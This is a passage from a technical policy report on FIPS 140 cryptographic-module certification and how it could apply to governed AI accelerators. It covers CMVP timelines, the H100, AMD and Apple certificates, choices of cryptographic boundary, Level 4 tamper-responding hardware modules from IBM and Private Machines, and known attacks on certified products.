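- Comment resolution: the laboratory answers the comments, with more testing if necessary, and the CMVP checks the answers.
- Finalization: both sides make a last check, and the CMVP issues the certificate.

The reviewers work from the laboratory's documents. They can ask for more tests but don't attack the module themselves, so the physical security result depends heavily on what the laboratory did and how well it described its work.

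If the laboratory doesn't answer comments within 90 days, the CMVP puts the module on hold, and after 180 days it normally drops the module from the queue. The CMVP may also drop a module if the process isn't complete within 24 months of the review starting.

A certified module stays on the active list for five years, according to NIST (2022). Modules certified under the older standard often had less time, because their certificates expired after five years or on 21 September 2026, whichever came first (atsec, *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP*, 2022).

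### Changes to a certified module

A certificate applies to specific versions of the hardware and firmware. The nShield 5s policy, for example, lists two revisions of the circuit board and one version of the main firmware. If the vendor changes either, the new version needs revalidation. The laboratory works out which requirements the change affects and repeats the tests where necessary.

The amount of work depends on the change. A vendor can submit a module as an update if less than 30 percent of its security features have changed, but the update waits in the same queue as new modules. The CMVP has a separate category for changes to the physical enclosure, with a queue meant to move faster. A firmware change can also affect the physical tests if the firmware controls the tamper response.

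This would be awkward for accelerators, whose makers regularly update firmware to fix bugs and security flaws. The operator of a certified accelerator might have to choose between the certified firmware and the newest version. A regulator that required certified versions would need a rule for urgent fixes, or operators could have to run firmware with a known flaw.

Vendors can also put several versions of a product on one certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* lists which differences between versions require new tests. If the amount of working memory differs, the vendor needs only a parts list as evidence, because the difference doesn't affect the cryptography. A change from one type of flash memory to another requires new tests, including one for zeroization, because the two types write and erase data differently. A vendor cannot reuse one module's physical test results for a module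 with a different cryptographic boundary.

An accelerator maker that sells one compute die with different numbers of memory stacks might therefore need separate physical tests if the boundary runs around the package, but probably not if it runs around the security processor alone. According to NIST, the CMVP added guidance called "Reusability of Physical Security Test Evidence" in September 2025, so vendors can presumably reuse results in at least some cases.

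### Fees and waiting times

The government's fees are small. NIST (2026) charges these amounts to review a new module:

| Security level | Standard fee | Extra fee for difficult reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| 4 | $19,000 | $4,000 |

The extra fee can apply when a module uses new technology or a new type of fabrication, as a tamper-responding accelerator package probably would. NIST charges $5,500 for an update and $2,500 for a change to the physical enclosure. The vendor also pays the laboratory a negotiated price and supplies the samples, some of which the physical tests will damage or destroy. Those costs are probably larger than NIST's fee, especially for a product as expensive as an AI accelerator.

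The process can take years. The dates below come from NIST's list of certificates and from sec-certs, a project that archives the CMVP's public lists. The H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator, Vera is an NVIDIA server processor, and the ENFORCER R2 is a hardware module from the company Private Machines.

| Module | Listed as under test | In the CMVP queue | Certificate | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
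| H100 | 22 February 2024 | By 12 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 29 months |
| ENFORCER R2 | 17 April 2024 | By 7 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | Nearly 31 months |
| Vera PSC | Unknown | 21 August 2026 | 23 November 2026 | 3 months, queue only |

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025) gives the starting dates for the H100 and the ENFORCER R2. Both were still on the under-test list on 20 August 2025. If the list was up to date, the H100 spent at least 18 months at the laboratory stage and the ENFORCER R2 at least 16. That stage includes every kind of test, as well as the time the vendor takes to write documents and fix problems, so the physical tests may account for little of it.

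Time in the queue varies a good deal. The ENFORCER R2 was already waiting for review on 7 September 2025, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, and it received its certificate 14 months later. An Intel networking module spent at least 341 days in the queue, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs.

The H100's last steps were much quicker. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), taken on 12 July, lists it as still waiting for review, and NIST issued the certificate 16 days later. The same snapshot lists a version of the nShield 5s as waiting for review 13 months after it joined the under-test list.

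The queue may now be getting shorter. It contained 270 modules in that snapshot, and NIST's list shows about 230 new certificates between 7 July and 26 November 2026, or roughly 50 a month. At that rate, the CMVP could clear the July queue in five to six months. The Vera PSC took three months. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for it shows four days for payment, 22 days of waiting, and then a review that began on 16 September. But some types of submission have faster queues, and the Vera PSC may have been in one.

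Accelerator makers replace their products in less than the longer of these times. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, more than four years before the chip's certificate was issued. It announced the next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024, less than a month after the H100 joined the under-test list. NVIDIA has since aimed to release a new data-center design every year. At that pace, it would release at least two new designs during a validation that takes 29 to 31 months.

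If a regulator allowed only certified accelerators, a delay like the H100's would keep new designs off the market for years or force the regulator to grant temporary approvals. The Vera PSC is more encouraging, because its certificate arrived in the second half of 2026, when NVIDIA had planned to release Vera. To match that timing, the maker of a governed accelerator would have to give the laboratory samples well before launch and could not change the physical design much afterwards.

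## The certificates held by AI accelerators and other processors

NVIDIA's H100 is the only AI accelerator that appears by name among the roughly 470 certificates that NIST issued between 15 January and 26 November 2026. Certificate #5446, issued on 28 July 2026, covers a hardware module named "H100 Tensor Core GPU". NIST's list of certificates doesn't show security levels, but *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, gives the level as 2.

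### What the H100 certificate establishes

An overall rating of Level 2 requires at least Level 2 physical security, so a laboratory must have found that the H100's covering is opaque and would show evidence of tampering. The H100 did not need a hard coating, environmental protection or tamper response for this rating.

Level 2 is the safer assumption for the physical level. It could be higher than the overall level, as it was for the IBM 4758, but Corsec mentions no such exception, and a consultancy announcing a client's success would have had good reason to mention one.

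Even so, the certificate is useful evidence that a hot commercial accelerator can meet the physical requirements of Level 2. Some H100 boards draw up to 700 watts. Wherever NVIDIA drew the cryptographic boundary, the laboratory would have had to test an outer surface of the package or the board, because a tester cannot use a knife on a block inside a die.

Neither NIST's list nor Corsec's announcement gives the boundary or the embodiment. The module's name suggests the whole GPU, but NVIDIA uses that name for both the chip and the boards that carry it, and AMD's certificates (below) show that a name can suggest far more than the boundary contains. Before relying on the certificate, a regulator should check the security policy for:

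- whether the boundary runs around a security block, the package or the accelerator board
- whether the memory stacks are inside it, and whether NVIDIA excluded them from the requirements
- whether the CMVP treated the package as a single chip
- which features provide the tamper evidence, and how often the owner should inspect them
- which areas NVIDIA marked as not applicable, especially non-invasive security

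A vendor may exclude a component inside the boundary from the requirements if it can show that the component doesn't affect the module's security. A boundary drawn around the whole package could therefore contain the memory stacks without requiring any protection for them. According to NIST, the CMVP issued guidance on excluded components in March 2023.

### Certificates of other accelerator makers

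No certificate from that period names NVIDIA's Blackwell or any of its main rivals (Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct). The same companies hold many certificates for other hardware. AMD's are for the security coprocessors in laptop and desktop processors, with code names such as Strix Halo and Granite Ridge. Amazon has one for a security engine on its Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage for its servers. Google has certificates for a hardware security module, a Titan security chip, and several circuit blocks that encrypt data or generate random numbers.

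An accelerator might still contain a certified block, since a module's name often doesn't identify the chip around it. Qualcomm's "Crypto Engine Core", for example, appears six times on the list without the name of a chip. NIST's *Certificate #4810* is for a Google module named "Non-Volatile Memory express (NVMe) Data Path Security Cluster (DPSC) Module". Only the description identifies it as a set of encryption engines, a sub-chip subsystem, for a Google chip called IN762. The CMVP certified it as a single chip at overall Level 1 under FIPS 140-2. Two modules with the same name received certificates in June and July 2026.

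NIST's *IUT List* of modules under test has five Google entries, all added on 25 February 2026, including this storage block and the random number generator. None of their names connects them to the TPU. To find out whether a particular accelerator contains a certified block, a reader would have to check the tested configurations on the individual certificates or ask the maker.

### Certifying a block inside a chip

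NVIDIA's other recent certificate, #5600 of 23 November 2026, is for a hardware module named "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module". NVIDIA pairs Vera with its GPUs, and PSC presumably stands for platform security controller, a small security processor built into the chip. The name suggests that the module's boundary encloses only this controller. sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026) confirms that NVIDIA submitted it under FIPS 140-3, but neither that entry nor NIST's list gives a level or an embodiment. A certificate for Vera doesn't cover the keys inside a GPU next to it.

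If the Vera PSC is a sub-chip subsystem, its certificate involves two perimeters. The cryptographic boundary surrounds only the PSC, while the physical perimeter is the outside of the chip that contains it. The physical protection has to be at the physical perimeter.

AMD's server processor Turin has a certificate of this kind, and its security policy shows how the two perimeters work. The module consists of a small Arm processor core, a random number generator, cryptographic hardware, fuses and firmware, according to AMD (2025). All of that hardware is on the die that handles the processor's input and output. The physical perimeter is the whole package, about 72 by 75 millimeters and 5.3 millimeters thick.

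AMD rates physical security at Level 1, and the only physical protection listed in the policy is an "opaque sealing coat" that the owner never has to inspect. Firmware security is at Level 3, life-cycle assurance is at Level 2, and non-invasive security is marked as not applicable. The overall level is 1.

A governed accelerator with a similar certificate would have several gaps:

- **Keys in transit.** Software elsewhere in the processor can pass keys into the Turin module and receive keys from it, including private signing keys, in plaintext. The certificate doesn't cover what happens to them outside the block.
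- **Keys at rest.** The Turin module keeps no keys when the power is off. Its fuses hold settings, version information and the security state. A governed accelerator needs an identity key that survives a restart, so its boundary would have to include the fuses or other memory that store the key.
- **Measurements.** Turin can compute a running hash of what is in memory, which is the sort of measurement that attestation relies on. AMD lists this function as non-approved, because it starts the hash from a non-standard value. This doesn't make it weak, but a regulator could not point to the certificate as evidence that the function is sound.

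Part of Turin's firmware is also stored in a flash chip outside the processor. At startup, code in the module's read-only memory loads this firmware and checks its signature using a public key stored in the same memory. An attacker with access to the board can rewrite the flash chip but should not be able to make the module accept the altered firmware. The same design would suit an accelerator, because the flash chip on its board could remain outside the boundary.

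Genoa, the previous generation of AMD's server processors, has an even smaller certified module. The module is called "AMD ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor", but AMD (2025) lists only three components inside its boundary: a piece of firmware, the coprocessor's circuit for RSA signatures and its circuit for one hash function. The module's only job is to check the signature on a database of keys during startup, after which it unloads itself from memory.

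The bootloader, the program that starts the processor, supplies the public key for that check from outside the module, along with the signature and the database. If an attacker could make the bootloader supply a different key, the attacker's signature would pass the check. Genoa has other protections against this, but they are outside the module's boundary, so the certificate doesn't cover them. On a governed accelerator, the public key of whoever sets the rules would have to be inside the boundary.

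With a small boundary, the laboratory has less to examine, and the vendor can change the rest of the chip without changing the module. According to NIST, the CMVP also has a submission route called "Port Sub Chip" for a vendor that moves a certified block into another chip. This route presumably takes less work than a new validation. An accelerator maker that kept the same security block from one yearly design to the next might avoid a wait like the H100's, which lasted 29 months.

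Storage companies already certify individual blocks of a chip. Micron, KIOXIA and Samsung all have recent certificates with "sub-chip" in their names. Google's repeated certificates may also be for blocks that it uses in several chips, since its combined cryptography and compression engine received two certificates within a week in November 2026.

### Whether a package with several dies counts as one chip

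On a literal reading of the standard's definitions, a package with a compute die and several memory stacks counts as a multiple-chip module. The classification matters most at Level 4, where it probably determines whether the package needs a tamper-detection envelope.

The CMVP has not applied the definition literally. NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025), for Genoa, gives the embodiment as "Single Chip". It covers seven processor models, including the EPYC 9654, which has 12 compute dies and a separate input/output die. AMD also claims a single-chip embodiment in its policy for Turin, where it calls the input/output die "a smaller die in the larger single chip embodiment". So for these modules, "chip" means the component that a customer buys and fits to a board, however many dies it contains.

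This is a helpful but limited precedent for an accelerator maker. Turin's certified hardware is all on one die, and so is Genoa's, as far as AMD's description shows. The CMVP therefore did not have to decide whether a module is still a single chip when its own wiring runs between dies. Both certificates are also at physical Level 1, where the two embodiments have almost the same requirements, so neither AMD nor the reviewers had much reason to dispute which one applied.

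If the boundary enclosed a whole accelerator package, the module would include the interposer and the thousands of connections between the compute die and its memory. An accelerator maker could argue that this wiring is much finer than a circuit board's and that an attacker has to open the package to reach it. A reviewer could reply that it is still easier to reach than wiring within a die, and that the rules for modules with several chips exist to protect this kind of connection.

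The published guidance doesn't seem to settle the matter. Item 2.3.B of the CMVP's implementation guidance covers sub-chip subsystems. NIST's log describes changes to it in March 2023 and March 2024, which concerned cross-references, validation status and moving the porting instructions to another document. None concerned the number of dies, and the log shows no later changes to the item through the end of 2025.

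The H100's security policy would be a better precedent than either AMD processor's, because the H100 package has a compute die and five or six memory stacks on an interposer. If NVIDIA drew the boundary around all of these parts and the CMVP recorded a single chip, other accelerator makers could cite the decision, though it would still be a decision at Level 2. A company planning a Level 4 package should get an answer from the CMVP before designing it, through the formal procedure called a "request for guidance". The CMVP posts its resolutions on the website of a user forum.

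The CMVP would probably accept a security block inside an accelerator package as a single-chip module, since it has done so for AMD's multi-die processors. It is much harder to predict whether it would accept a boundary around the whole package at Level 4.

### Apple's certificates with physical Level 3

Apple's certificates show that a mass-produced processor can exceed Level 2 for physical security. Four, dated May and June 2026 (#5289 and #5304 to #5306), are for hardware that Apple calls the Secure Key Store, in the processors it designs for its own devices. The names on these certificates end in "SL2/PHY3", which evidently means overall Level 2 with physical Level 3.

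Apple sells millions of these processors in consumer products. A single chip can therefore meet physical Level 3 with normal manufacturing, without an expensive housing like the one that protected the IBM 4758.

Some Apple processors seem not to have reached physical security level 3. Two more Secure Key Store certificates, #5303 and #5307, have names that end in "SL2" alone. They cover module versions 14.0 and 13.0, each of which also has a PHY3 certificate, so the difference is probably in the processors that Apple submitted.

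The radio maker Motorola Solutions similarly has separate Level 2 and Level 3 certificates for products built around the same cryptographic engine. A buyer who wants a particular level has to check the certificate number against the exact hardware, because the same product name may cover both levels.

Heat greatly limits how far Apple's example applies to accelerators. A phone processor uses a few watts, so its maker can cover the silicon with hard resin and still keep it cool enough. The maker of an accelerator that gives off a kilowatt through its top face has much less freedom in choosing what to put there.

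### What each boundary would protect

The table compares four places where the maker of a governed accelerator could draw the cryptographic boundary, on the assumption that the security block stores the identity key, the rules and the public key of whoever sets the rules.

| Boundary | What it adds to the certified module | What stays outside | Likely embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security block | Identity key, rules, firmware trust anchor, and the counter or clock | The circuits that do the computing, most session keys, model weights, and the wiring that carries the block's commands | Single chip, as a sub-chip subsystem |
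| Compute die | The computing circuits, the wiring from the block to them, and session keys held on the die | Model weights in the memory stacks, and traffic on the interposer | Single chip |
| Package | Memory stacks, interposer, and the weights and data on them | Firmware flash, voltage regulators, and links to other accelerators | Single chip if the CMVP follows its treatment of AMD's processors, otherwise multiple-chip embedded |
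| Accelerator board | Firmware flash, voltage regulators, and wiring between components on the board | The server, cables, and other accelerators | Multiple-chip embedded |

Being inside the boundary only means that the requirements apply. How hard the contents are to reach depends on the physical level, so a block at Level 3 might be much safer than a board at Level 1.

The right boundary depends on the purpose of the rules. If a regulator only wants signed reports of a chip's identity, the main thing to protect is the identity key, and a boundary around the security block would cover it. If the reports must also identify the firmware that is running, the circuits that measure the firmware need to be inside the boundary too. Otherwise, even if the security block itself were perfectly secure, an attacker could feed it false measurements and it would sign them.

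Enforcement needs a larger boundary, because a license that expires is only useful if the chip then stops computing. If the boundary surrounded only the block, the laboratory would check that the block protects its keys and makes the right decision, but not that the rest of the chip acts on that decision. An attacker might interfere with the signal that stops the computing circuits without touching the block. A boundary around the compute die would include that signal, but it would also bring far more circuitry and firmware into the validation, so routine updates to the accelerator could require new tests.

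To protect model weights from the holder of the chip, the cryptographic boundary must enclose at least the package, unless the compute die encrypts everything it sends to memory. Then a boundary around the die might be enough, because an attacker who tapped the interposer would see only encrypted data.

A limit on cluster size would restrict the connections between accelerators, which leave the board and so are outside every boundary in the table. The chip would have to enforce the limit by blocking communication with any device that cannot authenticate itself, and the circuits that do this would have to be inside the boundary.

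A maker could also combine these choices by putting a certified security block inside a certified board. In July 2024, the CMVP issued guidance on embedding one module in another. The combination would give a regulator separate evidence about the keys and about the hardware that acts on the block's decisions, but the board would still need a new validation with each major redesign.

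## What Level 3 and Level 4 hardware modules have looked like in service

Much of the evidence about Levels 3 and 4 comes from hardware security modules (HSMs), devices such as Entrust's nShield 5s that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data for other computers. Banks have used HSMs for decades, so these products show what strong physical protection requires of an owner.

### How common each level is

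NIST's active list had 771 certificates on 4 December 2026, about 300 of them for hardware. The list doesn't show how common each physical level is, because levels and embodiments appear only on the individual certificates. Counting overall levels would also miss modules such as Apple's Secure Key Store, whose physical level is higher than its overall level.

Sixteen hardware entries have a level in the name, which gives a rough indication of how common each level is. Nine of them, from Apple and Motorola Solutions, are labelled Level 3, at least for physical security, and the other seven are labelled Level 2. None is labelled Level 4, and neither is any of the 225 modules whose names NIST (2026) displayed on its under-test list on 28 November. This is a poor sample, because vendors seem to put the level in a name mainly to distinguish two versions of one product, but it fits the impression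 that Level 3 is an ordinary commercial target and Level 4 is rare.

Vendors have reached both levels in all three embodiments:

| Embodiment | Example at physical Level 3 | Example at physical Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-chip | Apple's Secure Key Store | IBM's S/390 CMOS coprocessor |
| Multiple-chip embedded | Entrust's nShield 5s | IBM's 4770 card |
| Multiple-chip standalone | nCipher's early nShield | Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 |

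### Level 3 cards

Marvell's NITROXIII cards are another example of an embedded module at Level 3. They plug into a server's PCIe slot and speed up encryption while keeping the keys on the card. The Indian company JISA Softech uses them in its CryptoBind appliances and has its own certificate for them, NIST's *Certificate #5219*, dated 31 March 2026. That certificate expires in May 2029, five years after Marvell received one for a product with the same name, so it seems to be based on Marvell's and to expire at the same time.

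JISA's certificate covers three hardware revisions, with about 80 part numbers in total. An accelerator maker that sells many versions of one board might hope to cover them with one certificate too, provided the differences don't affect security. JISA's certificate, like many others, marks non-invasive security as not applicable.

The certificate doesn't specify whether Marvell chose potting or a strong enclosure. A potted card such as the nShield 5s doesn't have to detect intrusion, so it needs no battery for that purpose and can sit on a shelf for years.

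Marvell is also seeking certificates for products that may be closer to an accelerator's security processor. The under-test list has two entries from March 2024, the eHSM32 and eHSM64, both with "Level 3 embedded Hardware Security Module" in their names. They are presumably circuit blocks for use inside larger chips. If they pass, accelerator makers would have a precedent for a Level 3 security block, although the maker of the finished chip would still have to provide the physical protection around it.

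### IBM's Level 4 coprocessors

IBM's coprocessors are expansion cards that receive requests from a host computer and process them inside a tamper-responding housing. According to NIST's *Certificate #3164* (2018), the 4767 works in some IBM Z mainframes and in some x86 and Power servers. IBM lists digital signatures and financial transactions as typical uses of the later 4770.

The 4758, the family's first model, was also certified at a lower physical security level than the Level 4 of certificate #121. According to Cryptsoft, a November 1999 certificate gave the 4758-013 physical Level 3, with environmental failure protection or testing added.

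Later models reached Level 4 overall. Cryptsoft lists the 4765 at that level in February 2011. The 4767 followed in 2018, the 4769 in 2021 and the 4770 in 2023. The 4764 and 4768 also received FIPS 140-2 certificates.

IBM's security policy for the 4770 (IBM, 2023) describes a module with two circuit boards, one for processing and one for the batteries. A tamper-detection envelope contains a sensing layer that IBM calls a matrix. A controller monitors the matrix, temperature and voltage, so the owner doesn't have to inspect the card.

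If someone penetrates the matrix, the following happens:

1. The tamper controller detects the break.
2. It clears a small battery-backed memory in less than a millisecond, overwriting the contents with zeros or random values.
3. It also erases the card's other memories that could contain secrets, including its working memory.
4. The card never starts again, because its startup code needs secrets that were in the battery-backed memory.

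The hardware does all this independently of the card's main firmware, so an attacker could not prevent the erasure by crashing or taking over that firmware.

Clearing the small battery-backed memory makes a much larger amount of data useless. The card's identity key, a private key that proves the card is genuine, is stored encrypted in flash memory, and the key that decrypts it is in the battery-backed memory. The card can therefore make its identity key unusable almost instantly, without waiting for the flash memory, which is slow to erase.

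An accelerator maker could copy this arrangement by storing the identity key in encrypted form and keeping the decryption key in battery-backed memory. If the identity key were set in fuses instead, an attacker might be able to read it with a microscope. The accelerator would need a working battery from the day it left the factory until the end of its life.

### Temperature, batteries and permanent loss

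The 4770 reacts to abnormal conditions in two ways. If the problem is moderate, the card goes into reset and stays there until conditions return to normal, with its keys intact. If the problem is severe, the card erases its keys and becomes permanently inoperable. IBM sets these limits:

| Condition | Card goes into reset | Card erases its keys permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
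| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | Below 4.76 V on the 5-volt supply | Below 2.4 V on the battery |
| High voltage | Above 5.89 V on the 5-volt supply | Above 6.28 V on the 5-volt supply, or above 4.2 V on the 3.3-volt supply or battery |

The temperature limits for erasure also apply while the card is in storage or in transit. Ordinary freight should stay within them, but a warehouse fire or an exceptionally cold winter might push a card outside them. The limits also make sense as a defense, because some kinds of memory keep their contents longer after losing power if they are very cold, and an attacker might try to freeze a card before cutting into it.

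The margin is much smaller on the hot side. The card stops working at about 83 °C, which should cut most of the heat it produces. But if nearby equipment warmed it by another seven degrees, the owner would lose the card. The card also erases its keys if its temperature changes too fast. An accelerator with a similar sensor would need generous limits, since its temperature can rise quickly when it starts a large job.

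The laboratory tested the hardness of the 4770's housing at −42 and 93 °C, just outside the range in which the card keeps its keys. An attacker who heats the housing to soften it, or cools it to make it brittle, therefore triggers the erasure before going beyond the tested temperatures. The nShield 5s lacks this protection because it only shuts down in the cold, and its stored keys remain.

The battery is a risk for the owner because a 4770 responds to the low voltage of a dead battery as it would to an attack, by disabling itself. An organization that keeps spare cards therefore has to maintain their batteries too. IBM's customers can't revive a disabled card, because IBM initializes each one at the factory and internal controls ensure that this can happen only once.

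An administrator can erase customer keys by command and keep using the card. But an owner who wants to retire the card can erase the keys that persist for its whole life, including its identity, only by deliberately triggering the tamper response, which destroys the card.

Customers can lose a card without losing their keys. The PKCS#11 version of the 4770 (PKCS#11 is a common programming interface for cryptographic hardware) keeps most of the keys on the host computer, encrypted under a wrapping key. Administrators can export the wrapping key in several parts using Shamir's secret sharing, which reveals nothing about the key to anyone with fewer than the required number of parts. They can then enter enough parts into a replacement card to continue using the encrypted keys.

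A governed accelerator could not offer this kind of backup for its identity key, because a second chip with the key could impersonate the first. A false alarm would cost the owner an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the regulator would have to remove one identity from its records and add another. Across many accelerators, even a low rate of false alarms could become expensive. False alarms would also give dishonest owners an excuse for missing chips, unless owners had to hand in the disabled ones.

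### Firmware updates in service

High-level modules are also slow to receive certified firmware. The 4770's certificate covered one set of firmware when NIST issued it in August 2023, and newer firmware was added nearly 19 months later, in March 2025, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). The certificate lists the newer firmware with four new part numbers and the old firmware with the six original ones, so an original card updated to the newer firmware would apparently no longer be certified.

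Large operators deal with this by keeping several versions in testing at once. On 28 November 2026, Amazon had four entries on NIST's under-test list for the HSM behind its AWS Key Management Service, covering different combinations of firmware and hardware. The oldest dated from November 2024.

Private Machines took a simpler approach with its ENFORCER R1. It installs the firmware for the R1's security functions at the factory, and nobody can change it after the product ships. This removes a route for attackers, but it also prevents the company from fixing flaws in units that customers already have. An accelerator maker could hardly accept that restriction for all its firmware, but it might accept it for a small piece of code that only protects the keys.

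### A single chip at Level 4

On 7 January 1999, IBM also received an overall Level 4 certificate for a single-chip module, the S/390 CMOS Cryptographic Coprocessor for its mainframes, according to Cryptsoft. The record lists no area with a different level.

This is the closest precedent for a Level 4 accelerator package, if the CMVP classed the package as a single chip. It shows that a commercial single-chip product could reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-1, but the requirements for Level 4 are now stricter. A cryptographic chip from the 1990s would also have been much smaller and cooler than an accelerator package, and probably had a single die, so the certificate is only weak evidence that a package with dozens of dies could reach Level 4.

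### Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 and R2

The ENFORCER R1 is the most relevant Level 4 product in one respect, because its envelope surrounds a complete small server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) classifies it as a multiple-chip standalone module. The cryptographic boundary is an outer metal box. Inside it, a tamper-sensitive membrane covers every side of a second metal box, which holds the server's motherboard, memory and drives.

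A secure microcontroller called the Security Anchor stores all the keys and monitors for intrusions. It constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks what comes back, according to Private Machines' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021). If someone breaks the membrane, the signal comes back wrong and the Security Anchor erases the keys. Because the signal is random, an attacker cannot simply record it and play it back while cutting the membrane.

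The product has some defenses that Level 4 did not require:

- The microcontroller's chip has its own protective shield, which triggers the tamper response if someone penetrates it. An attacker who got past the membrane would therefore face another layer.
- Filters on the power lines make it harder to infer keys from the module's power consumption.
- The inner metal box is grounded, so it blocks much of the electromagnetic radiation that could otherwise reveal what the circuits are doing.

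These would be useful on a governed accelerator. According to the policy, filtering the server's power keeps the signal an attacker can observe 100 to 350 decibels below the server's true power draw. This is Private Machines' own figure, and FIPS 140-2 had no standard test for it.

As with IBM's cards, tampering ends the R1's useful life, and Private Machines will not reinitialize a unit afterward. If someone else reinitialized one, it would lack the company's signed certificates, and clients that connected to it could detect this. The same method could let a regulator distinguish genuine governed accelerators from ones that someone had opened and rebuilt. The R1 also depends on a battery, and a red light warns the owner when it falls below 3 volts.

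However, the certificate excludes the server inside the box from the requirements and remains valid only while that server stays off. If anyone turns it on, the Security Anchor erases most of its keys and sets a flag that nobody can reset, which Private Machines calls the "lost cert ratchet". An external light turns blue, and the unit permanently loses its certified status, though its services keep working.

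The certified product was therefore a key store in a box with an idle server. Some of the marketing is hard to reconcile with this. *Private Machines*, a partner page from HashiCorp, which makes software for managing secrets, calls the ENFORCER SRX1 a "Level 4 certified cloud-ready server" and describes running HashiCorp's Vault software in a Level 4 certified environment. The SRX1 may differ from the R1, but if Vault ran on the R1's internal server, the certificate would no longer apply.

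A company could put an AI accelerator in a certified enclosure and truthfully advertise the enclosure's level, even if the certificate became invalid as soon as the accelerator started computing. A regulator should therefore ask whether the certificate covers the product during normal operation.

Despite the exclusion, the membrane probably still offers strong protection when the server is on, though the certificate is not evidence of this. The R1 keeps its identity key in that state, and Private Machines designed the enclosure, including the filters on its power supply, for a running server.

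The ENFORCER R2 received certificate #5569 under FIPS 140-3 on 9 November 2026, after nearly 31 months in testing and review. NIST's list shows neither its level nor whether its internal server may run. The R1 had Level 4, but the rules for that level have changed, so it would be risky to assume the R2 has it too. If the R2 did reach Level 4 with a running server inside, it would be much better evidence for accelerator makers than the R1.

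### How much heat the enclosures handle

None of the Level 4 enclosures with published details handles anywhere near the heat of an AI accelerator. IBM lists two power sources for the 4770, the PCIe slot and the battery. A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, so the card gives off no more than that in continuous use. Some H100 boards use 700 watts, more than nine times as much. IBM also makes a low-power version of the 4770, as it did for the 4769, which suggests that even the standard card's heat or power was a problem for some host computers.

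The ENFORCER R1 gives off almost no heat in its certified state, because only the microcontroller and its supporting circuits are running. When the server is on, the heat depends on the motherboard. Private Machines lists 33 permitted models, whose model numbers are those of small Supermicro server boards. Processors on such boards use up to roughly 100 watts, and memory and drives add some more.

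All of that heat has to get out through the membrane, because it covers the inner box completely and leaves no opening for cooling air. The design therefore suggests that tens of watts, and perhaps 100 or more, can pass through a sensing layer, but the vendor would have achieved this in a state that the certificate does not cover.

Neither product contains a GPU. The 4770 has PowerPC processors and a custom cryptographic chip. The R1's permitted parts are motherboards, memory and storage drives, with no graphics card or other accelerator.

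| Module | Running in its certified state | Likely heat | GPU inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4770 | The whole card | 75 watts at most | No |
| ENFORCER R1 | The security microcontroller | Very little | No |
| ENFORCER R1 with its server on | None, because the certificate is void | Up to roughly 100 watts, plus memory and drives | No |

This is weak evidence that a hotter Level 4 module is impossible. An HSM mostly does signing and encryption, which don't need a kilowatt, so vendors had little reason to design an enclosure that could remove that much heat. But the maker of a Level 4 accelerator with a full sensing envelope would have to solve the cooling problem without a certified example to copy.

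### Level 4 after the September 2026 sunset

The certificates of all the best-documented Level 4 modules have now expired:

| Module | Certificate | First issued | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCER R1 | #3932 | 24 May 2021 | 23 May 2026 |
| IBM 4769 | #4079 | 29 November 2021 | 21 September 2026 |
| IBM 4769, PKCS#11 version | #4553 | 27 July 2023 | 21 September 2026 |
| IBM 4770, PKCS#11 version | #4558 | 18 August 2023 | 21 September 2026 |

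The dates for the 4769 come from sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and its entry for the PKCS#11 version. The 4767's certificate is historical too. The 4770 was on the active list for barely three years.

The only hardware listed under IBM's name on the active list of 4 December 2026 is two flash storage modules, and no entry names a 47xx coprocessor. NIST shows two hardware certificates, #4987 and #5501, without a vendor or module name, and one of them could in principle be an IBM card.

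IBM did start the process for a new certificate. In October 2025, NIST's list of modules under test for FIPS 140-3 included the "IBM 4770-001 CCA Hardware Security Module", with a start date of 14 January 2025. CCA is IBM's own programming interface, so this is a different version from the PKCS#11 card. By 28 November 2026, the module's name was no longer on the list, though one entry was hidden.

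There are several possible explanations:

- The card may have moved on to the CMVP's review queue, which had 201 entries on 8 September 2026, 16 of them hidden, according to sec-certs.
- The CMVP may have removed the entry when it reached the 18-month limit in July 2026. Testing could still be going on.
- The card may already have a certificate under one of the unnamed entries. Certificate #4987 dates from March 2025, when the card was still in testing, so it can be ruled out. Certificate #5501, from 24 August 2026, has a plausible date, but no vendor's name connects it to IBM.

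Other modules on the active list may be Level 4 even if their names don't show it. The Private Machines product line is the only one described here with a named successor on the list, the ENFORCER R2. A regulator who wants a current example of Level 4 under the new rules could start by checking the level on certificate #5569.

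## What independent attacks have shown about certified hardware

Researchers outside the certification system have defeated several products that held FIPS 140 certificates. The table lists five cases, none of which required the attacker to open the hardware. Two of the cases also involve Common Criteria, which grades products by evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7, with a plus sign for extra requirements.

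| Product | Year | Certificate | What failed | Inside the certified part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 running banking software | 2001 | FIPS 140-1, Level 4 for the hardware | Commands in the banking software | No |
| SanDisk and Verbatim encrypted USB drives | 2010 | FIPS 140-2, Level 2 | Password check on the user's computer | No, according to NIST |
| Chunghwa Telecom HICOS smart card | 2013 | FIPS 140-2, Level 2; chip at EAL4+ | Random numbers used to make keys | Partly, because the cards seem to have run outside the certified mode |
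| Infineon security chips | 2017 | FIPS 140-2 for some devices; EAL5+ | Generation of RSA keys | Yes, at least under Common Criteria |
| SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2 | 2019 | FIPS 140-2, Level 3 | The module's own firmware | Yes, though perhaps in a different firmware version |

### Faults outside the certified part

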